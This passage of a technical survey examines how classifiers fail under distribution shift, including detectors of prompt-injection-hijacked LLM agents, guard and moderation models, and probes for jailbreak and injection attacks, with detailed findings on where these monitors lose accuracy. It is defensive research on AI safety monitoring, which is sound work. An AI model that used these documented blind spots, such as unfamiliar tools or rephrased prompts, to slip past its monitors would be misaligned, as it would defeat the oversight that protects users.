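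Little of the adapted model's low AUROC comes from the change of tables. The model reached only 0.72 on the rows used for training, 0.03 higher than on unseen tables. The continuous-text model fell much further, from 0.74 on its training rows to 0.60 on unseen tables. In the consumer table that Kindji and colleagues used for the column-shuffling test, the newer method scored 0.66 on unseen rows with no change of schema. The new design made the detector much less sensitive to the schema, but the task remained hard, perhaps because good generators leave few traces in a single row.

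A classifier can also recognise a table by the range and format of its values, not only by its column names. Kindji and colleagues divided the tables into social, financial and scientific groups, then trained detectors on one group and tested them on another. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than guessing. They then replaced all column names with labels such as `feature_3` and added noise to some of the synthetic training rows, but the best result was still only 0.55. Each detector had only four or five training tables, which may explain much of the failure. They conclude that new table structures are a greater challenge than a new domain alone, but none of their tests changed the domain while keeping the columns the same.

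The same four generators produced the synthetic rows for training and testing, so that part of the source did not change. Kindji, Rojas Barahona and colleagues (2024) defined a separate test for unseen generators in *Cross-table Synthetic Tabular Data Detection* but did not run it.

### Hijacked agents with unfamiliar tools

Prompt injection can make an agent act for the attacker. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a study from October 2026, tests detectors that look for signs of such hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls. It measures the novelty of the tools with a quantity called tool coverage:

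κ = test calls whose tool appeared in training / all test calls

A coverage of 1 means that every test call uses a tool that appears in the training records without attacks, and 0 means that none does.

Most of the experiments use AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent records from five domains: email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The study compares several ways of dividing the data:

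| Test | What changes | Tool coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard split | Nothing by design | 1 |
| New worlds | Fictional users, companies and dates | 1 |
| New tasks | Tasks | 1 |
| New domain | Subject matter and all tools | 0 |
| Masked names | Tool names only | From 1 to 0 |
| New benchmark | Tools, tasks, agents, attacks and labels | 0.075 |

New worlds and new tasks caused no detectable loss in performance. A classifier that only counted tool calls had an AUROC of 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 on the standard split, whereas Zavrak's detector did much worse on new tasks. This is because all tasks within an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools. Holding out tasks therefore tests how much a detector depends on tools only if different tasks use different tools.

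Holding out a domain has the opposite problem. Each of AgentDrift's 103 tools belongs to only one domain, so a detector trained without medical records has also trained without medical tools. Any drop in its performance could come from the subject, the tools or both. To separate the two, the researchers kept the standard split, with all five domains in both training and test data, and masked randomly selected tool names in the test data with an "unknown" marker. This lowered tool coverage without changing the subject matter.

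They compared three simple detectors. The behaviour classifier uses ten features, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' outputs, and does not identify individual tools. The combined classifier adds a count for each tool. The sequence model, a small recurrent neural network, reads the tools in order and also receives the ten features. Masking gave these AUROCs for the two classifiers:

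| Tool coverage | Behaviour classifier | Combined classifier | Advantage of adding tool counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.879 | +0.049 |
| 0.775 | 0.830 | 0.853 | +0.023 |
| 0.483 | 0.830 | 0.825 | −0.005 |
| 0.225 | 0.830 | 0.800 | −0.030 |
| 0.000 | 0.830 | 0.787 | **−0.043** |

The sequence model scored highest of the three at full coverage (0.936) and lowest at zero coverage (0.674). It fell below the combined classifier at some coverage between 0.775 and 0.483. A developer who compared the detectors only on familiar tools would therefore have chosen the wrong one for a setting where most tools are new.

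At zero coverage, the holding-out and masking tests give similar results. Averaged over the five domains, holding out a domain reduced AUROC by 0.07 for the combined classifier and 0.24 for the sequence model, while masking every name reduced it by 0.09 and 0.26. The behaviour classifier showed no significant change in any held-out domain. Unfamiliar tools can therefore account for roughly the whole drop in ranking, leaving little of it to attribute to the new subject. The comparison is approximate because the masking test ranks records from all five domains together, while the holding-out test ranks them within one domain.

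#### Why unfamiliar tools did so much damage

Some loss was unavoidable, because tool names contain useful information. But the behaviour classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.830 without identifying any tool, so losing the names need not have lowered the combined classifier's AUROC by more than 0.049 or the sequence model's by more than 0.106. Their remaining losses, 0.043 and 0.156, came from the way these models handled missing names. This split slightly understates the value of names, because two of the ten behavioural features count calls with words such as "send" or "delete" in the tool name, and masking left those counts unchanged.

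When every tool is unfamiliar, all the combined classifier's tool counts are zero. Its ranking then depends entirely on the ten behavioural features, whose weights it learned alongside the tool counts. Those weights work less well alone than the behaviour classifier's. The zero counts also add a constant to every score, which multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven in the held-out domains. This can cause a threshold failure, as in the masking test, where the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

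The sequence model has a special input for unknown tools, but no training record contained an unknown tool, so the model never learned a useful value for that input. Replacing 20% of the tools with the "unknown" marker during training fixed this. AUROC at zero coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794, with no loss at full coverage, and the false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every coverage level. Without this change, the false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

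A fixed threshold can still perform poorly on new subject matter. Another detector converts the full text of each step into an embedding, so it treats an unfamiliar tool name like any other text. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every held-out domain. At a fixed threshold, however, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

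AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. In a similar test on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, adding tool counts did not consistently go from helping to hurting.

### Memorised names, harder schemas or missing context

Researchers often interpret a drop on a new schema as a sign that the classifier memorised names. The new schema might instead make mistakes harder to recognise, or the old names might have supplied context that the new input lacks. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

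| Explanation | Classifier trained on the new schema | General model trained on neither schema | Effect of adding definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised names | Performs well | No drop | Little |
| Harder schema | Also performs worse | Drop | Little |
| Missing context | Also performs worse | Drop | Performance recovers |

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning*, attribute some failures on new tables to memorised headers. Their models write out the calculation that answers a question about a table, rather than classifying. When the researchers changed the headers, they found that the models had memorised links between particular headers and operations, which then became unreliable. Their training method therefore replaces headers with arbitrary words, such as "burger" for "revenue", in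 both the table and the question. The words differ from one example to the next, so the model can't learn a fixed link. The full method reduced the performance gap between domains from more than 10 percentage points to about 2. However, it also gives the model hints about the calculation and extra training on generated questions, so the improvement does not show how much of the original gap came from memorised headers.

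In the hijacked-agent study, AlignmentCheck prompts a general language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. Masking every tool name reduced its AUROC from 0.856 to 0.765. The model had no training on AgentDrift, so it could not have memorised associations between tool names and labels from the training set. Masking removed context about what the actions did, and nothing replaced it. General models also use field names when they predict numbers. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), their percentage error was 5.5 points lower with correct names than with the same names shuffled between fields.

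Harder databases can't explain the average drop for Richardson's verifiers, because the same eight databases appear in both tests. Missing definitions probably don't explain it either, since the fine-tuned models received each database's schema. Adding the schema barely changed a prompted judge's AUROC, which was 0.692 with only the question and query and 0.688 with the schema as well. But a query already contains the names of the columns it uses, so this doesn't show that names are unimportant. The remaining explanations include memorised names, unfamiliar subject matter and the problems with averaging and splitting. Renaming the columns within familiar databases would directly test whether memorised names contribute to the drop.

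The choice of new names affects what a renaming test can show, because a misleading name can hurt a classifier that made little use of the correct one. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested TabLLM, a language model that classifies table rows, on a credit dataset. TabLLM scored 0.09 higher with the correct column names than with altered ones, but 0.13 higher with the values alone than with the correct names. Removing the names also removed the surrounding text, so the paper recommends replacing the names with neutral labels such as `feature_001` and leaving everything else unchanged.

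Tool calls allow a stricter comparison, because a description can convey what a tool does even if its name is meaningless. *Hammer* (2024) replaces tool and parameter names with random strings during training so that a model has to use the descriptions. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to the training data of a verifier that checks each part of a tool call.

The developer of the office assistant could train two versions of the classifier on the same bank records, one with the original names and one with random names, and give both versions the tool descriptions. The developer would then test both on the same calls in the original schema and in a translated one. If only the version trained on original names does worse after translation, memorised names are the likely cause. If both do worse, the developer can prompt a general model to judge the translated calls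 with and without fuller definitions. If the fuller definitions improve its results, that suggests the problem is missing context rather than a harder schema.

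## What happens when the labels or the policy change?

A label-schema shift changes which answers count as right, whereas renaming a tool does not. The bank might add classes so that its classifier identifies the kind of error instead of only flagging it. Or it might start counting unnecessary calls as errors, which keeps the classes "wrong" and "correct" but moves the boundary between them. An ordinary fine-tuned classifier fails in both cases, for different reasons.

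### Classes without an output

Most fine-tuned classifiers end in a layer that has one set of weights for each class. The network condenses the input into a vector h, and the layer computes a score for every class k,

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

and picks the class with the highest score. A class that was missing from training has no weights w_k, so no input can ever produce it.

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) showed the effect of changing labels using CLINC150, a collection of virtual assistant requests labelled with 150 intents, such as asking for an account balance. They split the intents evenly between two imaginary apps and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on app A. It was 96.8% accurate on app A and exactly 0% accurate on app B. Claude Haiku, a general model given the relevant app's list of intents but no training examples, was 94.3% accurate on app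 A and 93.9% on app B.

The 0% follows from the design of the output layer. RoBERTa would have scored 0% even if its vectors had separated app B's intents perfectly. A tester could measure how much of its learning carries over by keeping the network, replacing only the output layer, and training the new layer on a few labelled requests from app B. Rodrigues and Vas note that real apps may share some intents, which could raise the score above 0%, but accuracy on the new app still couldn't exceed the share of its requests that belong to shared intents.

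A classifier with fixed classes can at least learn to reject requests that fit none of them. CLINC150 includes 1,000 test requests outside all 150 intents. A RoBERTa trained on every intent and some out-of-scope examples recognised 58.1% of these out-of-scope test requests, and Claude Haiku recognised 85.6%. Their F1 scores (0.730 and 0.850) imply a precision of about 98% for RoBERTa and 84% for Claude Haiku, which means that RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 10 of the 4,500 in-scope requests and Claude Haiku about 160. Claude Haiku's higher recall may therefore come partly from rejecting requests more readily, rather than from being better at telling the two kinds apart.

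### The same classes under a new rule

When the bank starts counting unnecessary calls as errors, the classifier already has both of the outputs it needs. What it lacks is any sign that the rule has changed. It gives each record the same verdict as before, so on every record whose correct label has changed, it is right under exactly one of the two rules. If q is the share of such records and a is the accuracy on the rest,

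accuracy under old rule + accuracy under new rule = 2(1 − q)a + q

If a new rule changes the labels of a fraction q of the records, the average of a classifier's accuracies under the old and new rules can't exceed 1 − q/2, however good the classifier is. Suppose a classifier is 92% accurate under the old rule on every kind of record, and the new rule changes 10% of the labels. Its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 84%. More training on the old labels would make it more accurate on the unchanged records but less accurate on the changed ones. Only new labels or access to the rule itself can lift the limit.

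### Three ways to score across label schemas

Suppose a detector has labels for six kinds of tool-call error, as in the data of Yeats and colleagues, and a tester wants to use a dataset with eight kinds, as in *ToolCritic*. In this invented example, the two lists share four kinds. The new dataset has 1,000 wrong calls, and 600 of them contain a shared kind of error. The detector labels 480 of these correctly, gives 80 the wrong label and misses 40. The other 400 calls contain kinds of error that the detector has no label for, and it flags 340 of them under one of its six labels.

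| Scoring method | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact kind, all wrong calls | 48% | Transfer and missing classes combined |
| Exact kind, shared classes only | 80% | Transfer of the classes that the detector knows |
| Common coarse label, "wrong" | 90% | Whether the broad judgement survives |
| New definitions as input | Requires a different classifier | Whether a classifier can apply definitions it has not seen |

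All the percentages describe the same detector. The highest possible score on the measure that gave 48% is 60%, because the detector has no label for the other 400 errors. Scoring only shared classes removes that limit but gives no credit for detecting unfamiliar errors and no penalty for missing them. The tester also has to decide whether the detector may still predict its two unshared classes. Blocking those predictions could lead it to label some of the 80 misnamed errors correctly.

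Coarse labels allow the widest comparison, but the result depends on how the tester maps finer labels onto them. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares moderation models on benchmarks with two classes, safe and unsafe. One of the models, Qwen3Guard, also has a class for controversial content, which the tester must count as either safe or unsafe.

Such a decision affected the scores of Zaratiana and colleagues' own model, GLiGuard, which predicts "safe" or "unsafe" and, separately, the categories of harm that apply. They tried counting a prompt as unsafe whenever the model named any harm category, even if its main verdict was "safe". This raised macro-F1 from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. With the same model and the same predictions, a tester comparing the two benchmarks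 would measure a gap of 23 points using the main verdict alone and 30 points when harm categories also counted.

### Missing labels in PIIBench

Detectors of personal information mark each name, address or card number in a text and state its type, but the labels for these types vary especially widely. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten datasets that used more than 80 different labels and mapped these to 48 common types. Jha then tested eight existing systems on 1,398 records containing 3,383 mentions of the 48 types. A prediction counted as correct only if its start, end and type all matched the annotation. F1 scores ranged from 0.041 to 0.139, with the highest from Microsoft's Presidio, which combines pattern-matching rules with a language-processing model.

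Jha concludes that existing systems are confined to the domains of their training data. Missing labels are certainly part of the problem. Financial entities, which come from tags in company filings, make up 873 of the 3,383 mentions, and only one of the eight systems has a label for them. The effect on recall is easy to calculate. If c is the share of mentions whose type a system can output, then

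overall recall = c × recall on the types it can output

One system, a version of the language model BERT trained on news articles, labels only people, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names. These types account for 1,334 mentions, so c is 39%. Even if the system found all of them and made no mistakes, its F1 would be only 0.57.

However, its actual F1 was 0.066, so most of the shortfall has other causes. Its overall recall of 5.6% is about 190 mentions, or 14% of those it has a label for. A lack of labels doesn't fully explain the result for the financial-entity system either. That system had 70% precision and 2% recall, which Jha interprets as meaning that it was accurate inside its domain and made few predictions outside it. But a recall of 2% is about 72 mentions. Even if all of them were financial, the system missed 92% of the financial entities, although it had trained on the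 dataset that supplies nearly all of those entities.

The common labels may explain some of these failures. The mapping places gender, age, height and eye colour under "person", so a detector would have to mark an eye colour as a person to get full credit. Other types are separate but overlap, such as "person" and "name", or "address" and "street address". Jha's mapping rules merge "company" into "organisation", but the published counts still list "company" separately, with 60,655 mentions. A detector that labels a firm as an organisation when the annotation has "company" makes two errors, a false positive and a miss.

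An F1 of 0.14 therefore reflects missing classes, mismatched labels, disagreements about where a mention begins and ends, and real detection failures. Reporting c and the score on covered types separately would isolate the effect of the missing classes. A tester could also detect mismatched labels by counting predictions with the right position but the wrong type. A high count for one pair of types, such as "organisation" and "company", would suggest a fault in the mapping.

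### Labels as part of the input

A classifier can avoid the fixed output layer by reading the possible labels along with the text. GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters, works as follows:

1. The input begins with the name of a task, such as prompt safety, followed by its labels. A special marker stands before each label, and the text to be judged comes last.
2. A transformer reads the whole sequence at once. The vector e_i at the marker for label i therefore reflects that label, the other labels and the text.
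3. One small network, ψ, converts each of these vectors into a score, s_i = ψ(e_i).
4. If only one label can apply, the model chooses the one with the highest score. If several can apply, it selects every label whose probability is at least 0.5.

The network ψ is the same for every label, so users can add a new label by including its name in the input, without adding new weights. A single pass can also cover several tasks, such as prompt safety, 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies.

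GLiGuard's average macro-F1 was 87.7 on five harmful-prompt benchmarks, compared with 89.4 for the best of six models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. This is evidence that a small classifier can use labels supplied in the input, but not that it can use unfamiliar ones, because all five benchmarks reduce to safe and unsafe, which were also labels in training. Zaratiana and colleagues claim only that users can combine the tasks the model supports, and they leave other moderation schemas to future work.

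*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) includes a test with unfamiliar labels. Despite the similar name, GLiNER Guard is a different family of models. All three versions accept labels as input and were trained on the same 467,273 examples of safety classification and personal information. The two compact versions started from a general language encoder that had not been trained on label lists. One reads labels and text together, while the other encodes them separately so that the label vectors can be reused. The third version, Omni, started from GLiNER2, which was already trained to extract and classify information using whatever labels it is given.

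| Test | Compact, joint | Compact, separate | Omni | GLiNER2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks (average F1) | 73.8 | 74.3 | **76.9** | 66.6 |
| 77 banking intents (accuracy) | 8 | 1 | 59 | **70** |
| Sentiment of film reviews (accuracy) | 62 | 50 | 74 | **86** |
| Names in five new domains (F1) | 13.6 | 14.7 | 51.4 | **59.0** |
| Russian taxpayer numbers (F1) | 0 | 0 | 96.6 | **97.2** |

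The compact versions come close to Omni on safety but perform very poorly on new labels. The version that encodes labels separately did no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of 1.3% with 77 intents and 50% with two sentiments. Unlike RoBERTa on app B, these models were able to output the right answer, but they had learned to match text only with the labels in their training data.

The first three transfer tests also change the task and the subject, so unfamiliar labels are not the only possible explanation for the results. The last row is closer to a change of labels alone, because finding personal information was one of the training tasks. The training labels included national identity numbers and bank accounts but had no separate type for taxpayer numbers. All four models had an F1 of at least 97 in the same benchmark on email addresses, which did have a training label. The texts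 are Russian, while the public training data for personal information are mostly English, so language may account for some of the difficulty.

Omni's results suggest that earlier practice with many label sets matters more than the ability to accept labels. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Omni is larger (209 million parameters against about 146 million) and uses a different language encoder. Specialising GLiNER2 by fine-tuning it on safety data raised its safety score by 10 points but lowered its accuracy on banking intents by 11.

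### Reading a policy or memorising it

Moderation policies are longer than labels and change more often. *GSPR* (2025) warns that guard models trained on a fixed list of risks may not correctly interpret a new one, such as a school's rules on academic integrity. Several projects therefore include the policy in the input. *DynaGuard* (2025) pairs 40,000 custom policies with simulated conversations that follow or violate them, and tests on human-written policies outside the training set's scope. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to work with unseen lists of risks.

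A classifier that is given the policy may not use it. If every training record comes with the same policy, the policy text carries no information about the label. Even with many policies, a classifier can ignore them if the record alone is usually enough to predict the label. It can also memorise which labels go with which policy text, which helps only while the text stays the same.

An experiment in *UniGuard* (2026) is consistent with this concern. It added data with explicit safety policies to the training of a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model. The model's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on PolicyGuardBench, the source of those policies, but improved little on two other benchmarks, ATBench and DynaBench. The paper attributes the improvement to the training and test policies sharing a safety domain, and concludes that including policy text is not enough by itself to make a model generalise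 across formats. The benchmarks differ in more than their policies, so the experiment can't show whether the model had trouble with the new rules or the new formats.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image guard models, changes the training data to discourage memorising. It shows the model the same image twice, once with a policy that requires blocking it and once with a policy that permits it. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it is right exactly once. The training set has 1,908 such pairs. It also contains rephrased policies, so the model can't tie a verdict to particular wording. The training-only policies are separate from the 28 that the benchmark uses for evaluation.

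The same idea works as a test. For the office assistant, the developer could keep the tool calls fixed and change only the policy:

| Policy in the input | Correct response | A failure suggests that the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original verdicts | Has not learned the task |
| Reworded, same meaning | Same verdicts | Depends on familiar wording |
| Edited, new meaning | Changed verdicts on the affected calls | Ignores or misreads the policy |

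Ordinary accuracy can hide the failure in the last row. If the edit affects only 10% of the calls, a classifier that ignores the policy loses at most 10 points. A stricter score covers only the affected calls and counts a call as correct only if the classifier's verdicts are right under both policies. A classifier that ignores the policy then scores 0. The edited policies should be kept out of the training data, because otherwise the classifier could pass by memorising each version.

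### Sealed tests of new decisions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Decision Models*, tested whether broader training helps language models apply unfamiliar rules and labels. Their models receive a text, a question or rule, and a list of possible answers, each with a letter. Instead of writing a reply, the model computes a score z for every letter in a single pass, and

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_y′)

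gives a probability for each answer y, where the sum runs over the answers on the list.

A classifier's accuracy can rise on familiar schemas while barely changing on new ones. Laya, an encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, was 37.4% accurate on a benchmark of workflow decisions, and a version that its developers fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data reached 76.2%. On 35 new kinds of decision, the original scored 33.3% and the fine-tuned version 33.8%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 27-billion-parameter model. Adding training data from the sources of a public benchmark raised accuracy on eight parts of that benchmark from 82.6% to 89.1%, but changed accuracy on two sets of new decisions by half a percentage point or less.

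They therefore made the training data more varied by adding decisions with many domains, rules and label meanings, and by having a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, invent tasks. Qwen reasoned through each task four times, and they trained their own models to reproduce the distribution of its four answers without the reasoning.

#### How the tests were built

Chen and colleagues built two test sets after they had fixed the main models, to avoid adapting their method to the tests. They recorded a hash of each file, so that any later change would be detectable, and wrote down the main comparison in advance. Then they ran all the models once on each set.

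The set of new schemas, DecisionVista-Synth, has 1,505 items in 35 families, which range from allocating capacity to grading with a rubric. Four language models wrote the items. For each item, the other three models picked a label without seeing the intended answer, and Chen and colleagues kept the item if at least two of them chose that answer. They also compared each family with the training tasks to exclude close matches.

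One family asks how a dog may travel on a ferry. Under the policy, a verified assistance dog may use the passenger deck if its registered handler is on board, even when the sailing does not admit pets. An ordinary pet may travel in a kennel if the sailing admits pets. Three items describe the same assistance dog and change only two facts:

| Ordinary pets | Person with the dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|
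| Prohibited | Legal assistant | Not permitted |
| Prohibited | Registered handler | Passenger deck |
| Allowed | Legal assistant | Kennel only |

Every item includes a booking email that calls the animal an assistance dog, so a model that relied on that phrase would get at least two of the three wrong.

The other set, DecisionVista-Human, has 2,299 human-labelled items from eight datasets that were absent from training. Some of its task types may still have appeared in training. For example, it includes CommonsenseQA 2.0, and the training data include the original CommonsenseQA.

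#### What they found

The table gives the average gain in accuracy from the more varied training across three language models, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Comparison | New schemas | New human-labelled datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained for the same number of steps | +1.8 (0.6 to 3.1) | +1.5 (0.9 to 2.2) |
| Baseline selected on validation data | +0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) | +0.8 (0.2 to 1.4) |

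Chen and colleagues pre-registered the comparison in the first row, which prevented them from choosing a flattering result but also committed them to a weak baseline. The baseline had less data, so it was trained for almost three passes over that data, which they acknowledge was too many. They added the second row after seeing the results, and in that comparison the gain on new schemas was no longer statistically significant.

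The gain over the registered baseline was 2.9 points on the development sets that had guided their choices, compared with 1.8 and 1.5 on the sealed sets. A likely reason is that those choices were fitted to the development sets, although the sets also differ in content.

Most of the improvement on new schemas came from ordinary training. For the smallest of the three models, accuracy was 52.5% without training on decisions, 64.5% with the registered baseline and 66.8% with the more varied data. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model learning how to report a decision it could already largely make. If so, a model may score poorly on a new schema partly because the way of answering is unfamiliar.

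Low accuracy on a new schema may also reflect a rule that is hard to apply in one pass. Models did far better on the new schemas when they could reason in writing before answering. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy by 15–18 points by sending only the uncertain items to a reasoning model, but reasoning on every item was still 2–7 points better. In a separate analysis, the largest gains came on exact calculations with dates and numbers, where reasoning raised accuracy from 56–66% to 98–100%. Testers should therefore compare a classifier's accuracy on a new policy with its accuracy on a familiar policy of similar complexity, so that they don't mistake the difficulty of the policy for a failure to adapt.

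The labels in DecisionVista-Synth record agreement between language models, which can share mistakes. The human-labelled set supports the direction of the result but can't confirm those labels. Each new family also has its own subject, rule and answers, so the gains reflect performance on unfamiliar decisions in general. Measuring the effect of the rule alone would require testing the same ferry records under a different travel policy.

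## What happens when the data come from somewhere else?

If the bank adopts a different agent model and hires new annotators, the classifier may do worse even if the tasks, tools and labelling rule stay the same. Source also matters during training, because a classifier trained on several pooled datasets can learn to recognise where an example came from instead of judging it.

### Traces that a source leaves

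A tester can check whether sources leave traces in their data by training a classifier to tell the sources apart. Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 for photograph collections, and *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts it to text, using a classifier that predicts which of m language models wrote a passage. Accuracy above 1/m on unseen passages means that the models' outputs differ in some detectable way.

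Differences in collection and filtering can make datasets distinguishable even when their text comes from the same source. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared large text datasets that all come from one public web archive. A small classifier correctly identified whether a text came from C4 or FineWeb 87.4% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers who had studied samples of both datasets averaged 63%.

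Such differences can affect performance. Mansour and Heckel also trained language models on each collection and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When tested on FineWeb, a model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 39.2, compared with 34.4 for a model trained on FineWeb. A model trained on the same amount of text from a mixture of seven collections had a perplexity of 34.8.

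Removing line breaks, list markers and extra spaces reduced the classifier's accuracy on C4 and FineWeb from 87.4% to 72.4%, so formatting accounts for part of the trace. The rest must come from vocabulary, content or subtler features of style.

Language models also differ in how they write. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. The classifier remained accurate when the prompts controlled length and format. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, so much of the difference between models is in word choice. Responses from one model under different sampling settings were almost indistinguishable.

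Annotators who write examples leave a recognisable style in the data, and *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that models did not generalise to examples by writers absent from training. Annotators who only assign labels can still affect the data through their standards. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether an assistant should move a meeting without asking first. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how individual people would rate a text, but the models did not generalise well to unseen raters.

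### When the dataset gives away the label

Recognising the source does little harm if the source is unrelated to the label. It becomes a shortcut when each dataset consists mostly of one class. For a prompt x and datasets g,

P(attack | x) = Σ P(g | x) · P(attack | x, g)

If each dataset contains only attacks or only ordinary prompts, the last factor is always 0 or 1. The sum is then the probability that x came from one of the attack datasets, so a classifier can fit the training data perfectly without learning what an attack is.

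Fomin's collection of seventeen datasets comes close to this case. Someone who knew only which dataset each prompt came from and the share of attacks in that dataset could label about 90% of the 105,000 prompts correctly by choosing the dataset's majority class. Using the share of attacks as the score would give an AUROC of about 0.97. This method would not work for a prompt from an eighteenth dataset, because the share of attacks there would be unknown.

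Fomin's classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 5.6%. This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the attack detectors used it. Some datasets are easy to recognise for innocent reasons. Every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, begins with the same system message.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what such detectors learn. They trained probes on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, so a prompt's dataset always determined its label. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe was 99.5% accurate on unseen prompts from the same two datasets but recognised only 29% of the harmful prompts in another dataset, HarmBench.

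GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three language models and four datasets of harmful prompts, the probes still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes flagged at most 17%. Phrasing therefore caused most of the false alarms. The harmful content also had some influence, since the probes had flagged nearly all the original prompts.

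### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's experiment covers a much wider range of sources. The attack datasets include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and instructions hidden in emails, tables or software tool responses. The ordinary prompts include Enron emails and several collections of general questions and instructions. Attacks make up 47% of the total.

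For each dataset D_i in the full collection D, the leave-one-dataset-out score is

LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i)

where f_{D∖D_i} is a probe trained on every dataset except D_i, and the metric can be accuracy or AUROC. Fomin also pooled the predictions from all the left-out datasets and compared their AUROC with the result of ordinary cross-validation:

| Language model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out | Inflation (points) |
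|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The Qwen probes lose about twice as much as the other two, which could not have been predicted from the nearly identical random-split scores. The models differ even more on single datasets. When InjecAgent, which contains attacks hidden in tool responses, was left out of training, the Llama probe recognised 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model recognised none.

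Pooling may account for some of the inflation. Each left-out dataset has its own probe, and the pooled AUROC combines scores from seventeen probes as if they shared a scale. For the Llama probes, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, which suggests that the scales do not match. But ranking was also poor within some datasets. On BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, AUROC was only 0.655.

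Six datasets have official test sets, which allowed Fomin to compare the Llama probe's accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in training:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | **25.4** |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
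| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

These gaps are close to target-side drops, because both accuracies refer to the same dataset. Left-out accuracy is about 78% on both Qualifire and Deepset, but only Deepset is still hard for a probe that trained on it. The small gaps are imprecise, because Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts and the two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples.

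The gap is largest for Jayavibhav, which is half attacks and half ordinary prompts. Because of this balance, recognising the dataset doesn't help predict the label, so the probe must have learned something else that the other datasets lack, such as a particular style of attack or labelling standard.

The type of attack does not explain the variation either. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe recognised 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Leaving out both at once reduced accuracy on the pair from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on each had evidently helped the probe recognise the other, so a leave-one-dataset-out test can understate the drop in accuracy when a similar dataset stays in training.

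#### Finding shortcut features

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts inside the probes. This network re-expresses a language model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. The features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. One that Fomin examined responds to toxic roleplay.

A linear classifier gives each feature j a coefficient, w_j. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and calculated how much of the coefficient survived in the worst case:

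r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j)

where w_j^(−i) is the coefficient when dataset i is missing. If a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all the datasets and 0.1 without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.05. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5.

By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The share depends on the cut-off. For Llama it was 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely distinguished attacks from ordinary prompts. The other six were much more active on attacks, so a tester who checked only how well each feature separates the classes would have missed them.

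Low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. Suppose a feature detects attempts to extract a password, and only one dataset contains such attempts. Without that dataset, the feature has nothing to predict and its coefficient shrinks, although it is a genuine sign of an attack. Mosscap was in fact the dataset responsible for the most shortcuts, with six.

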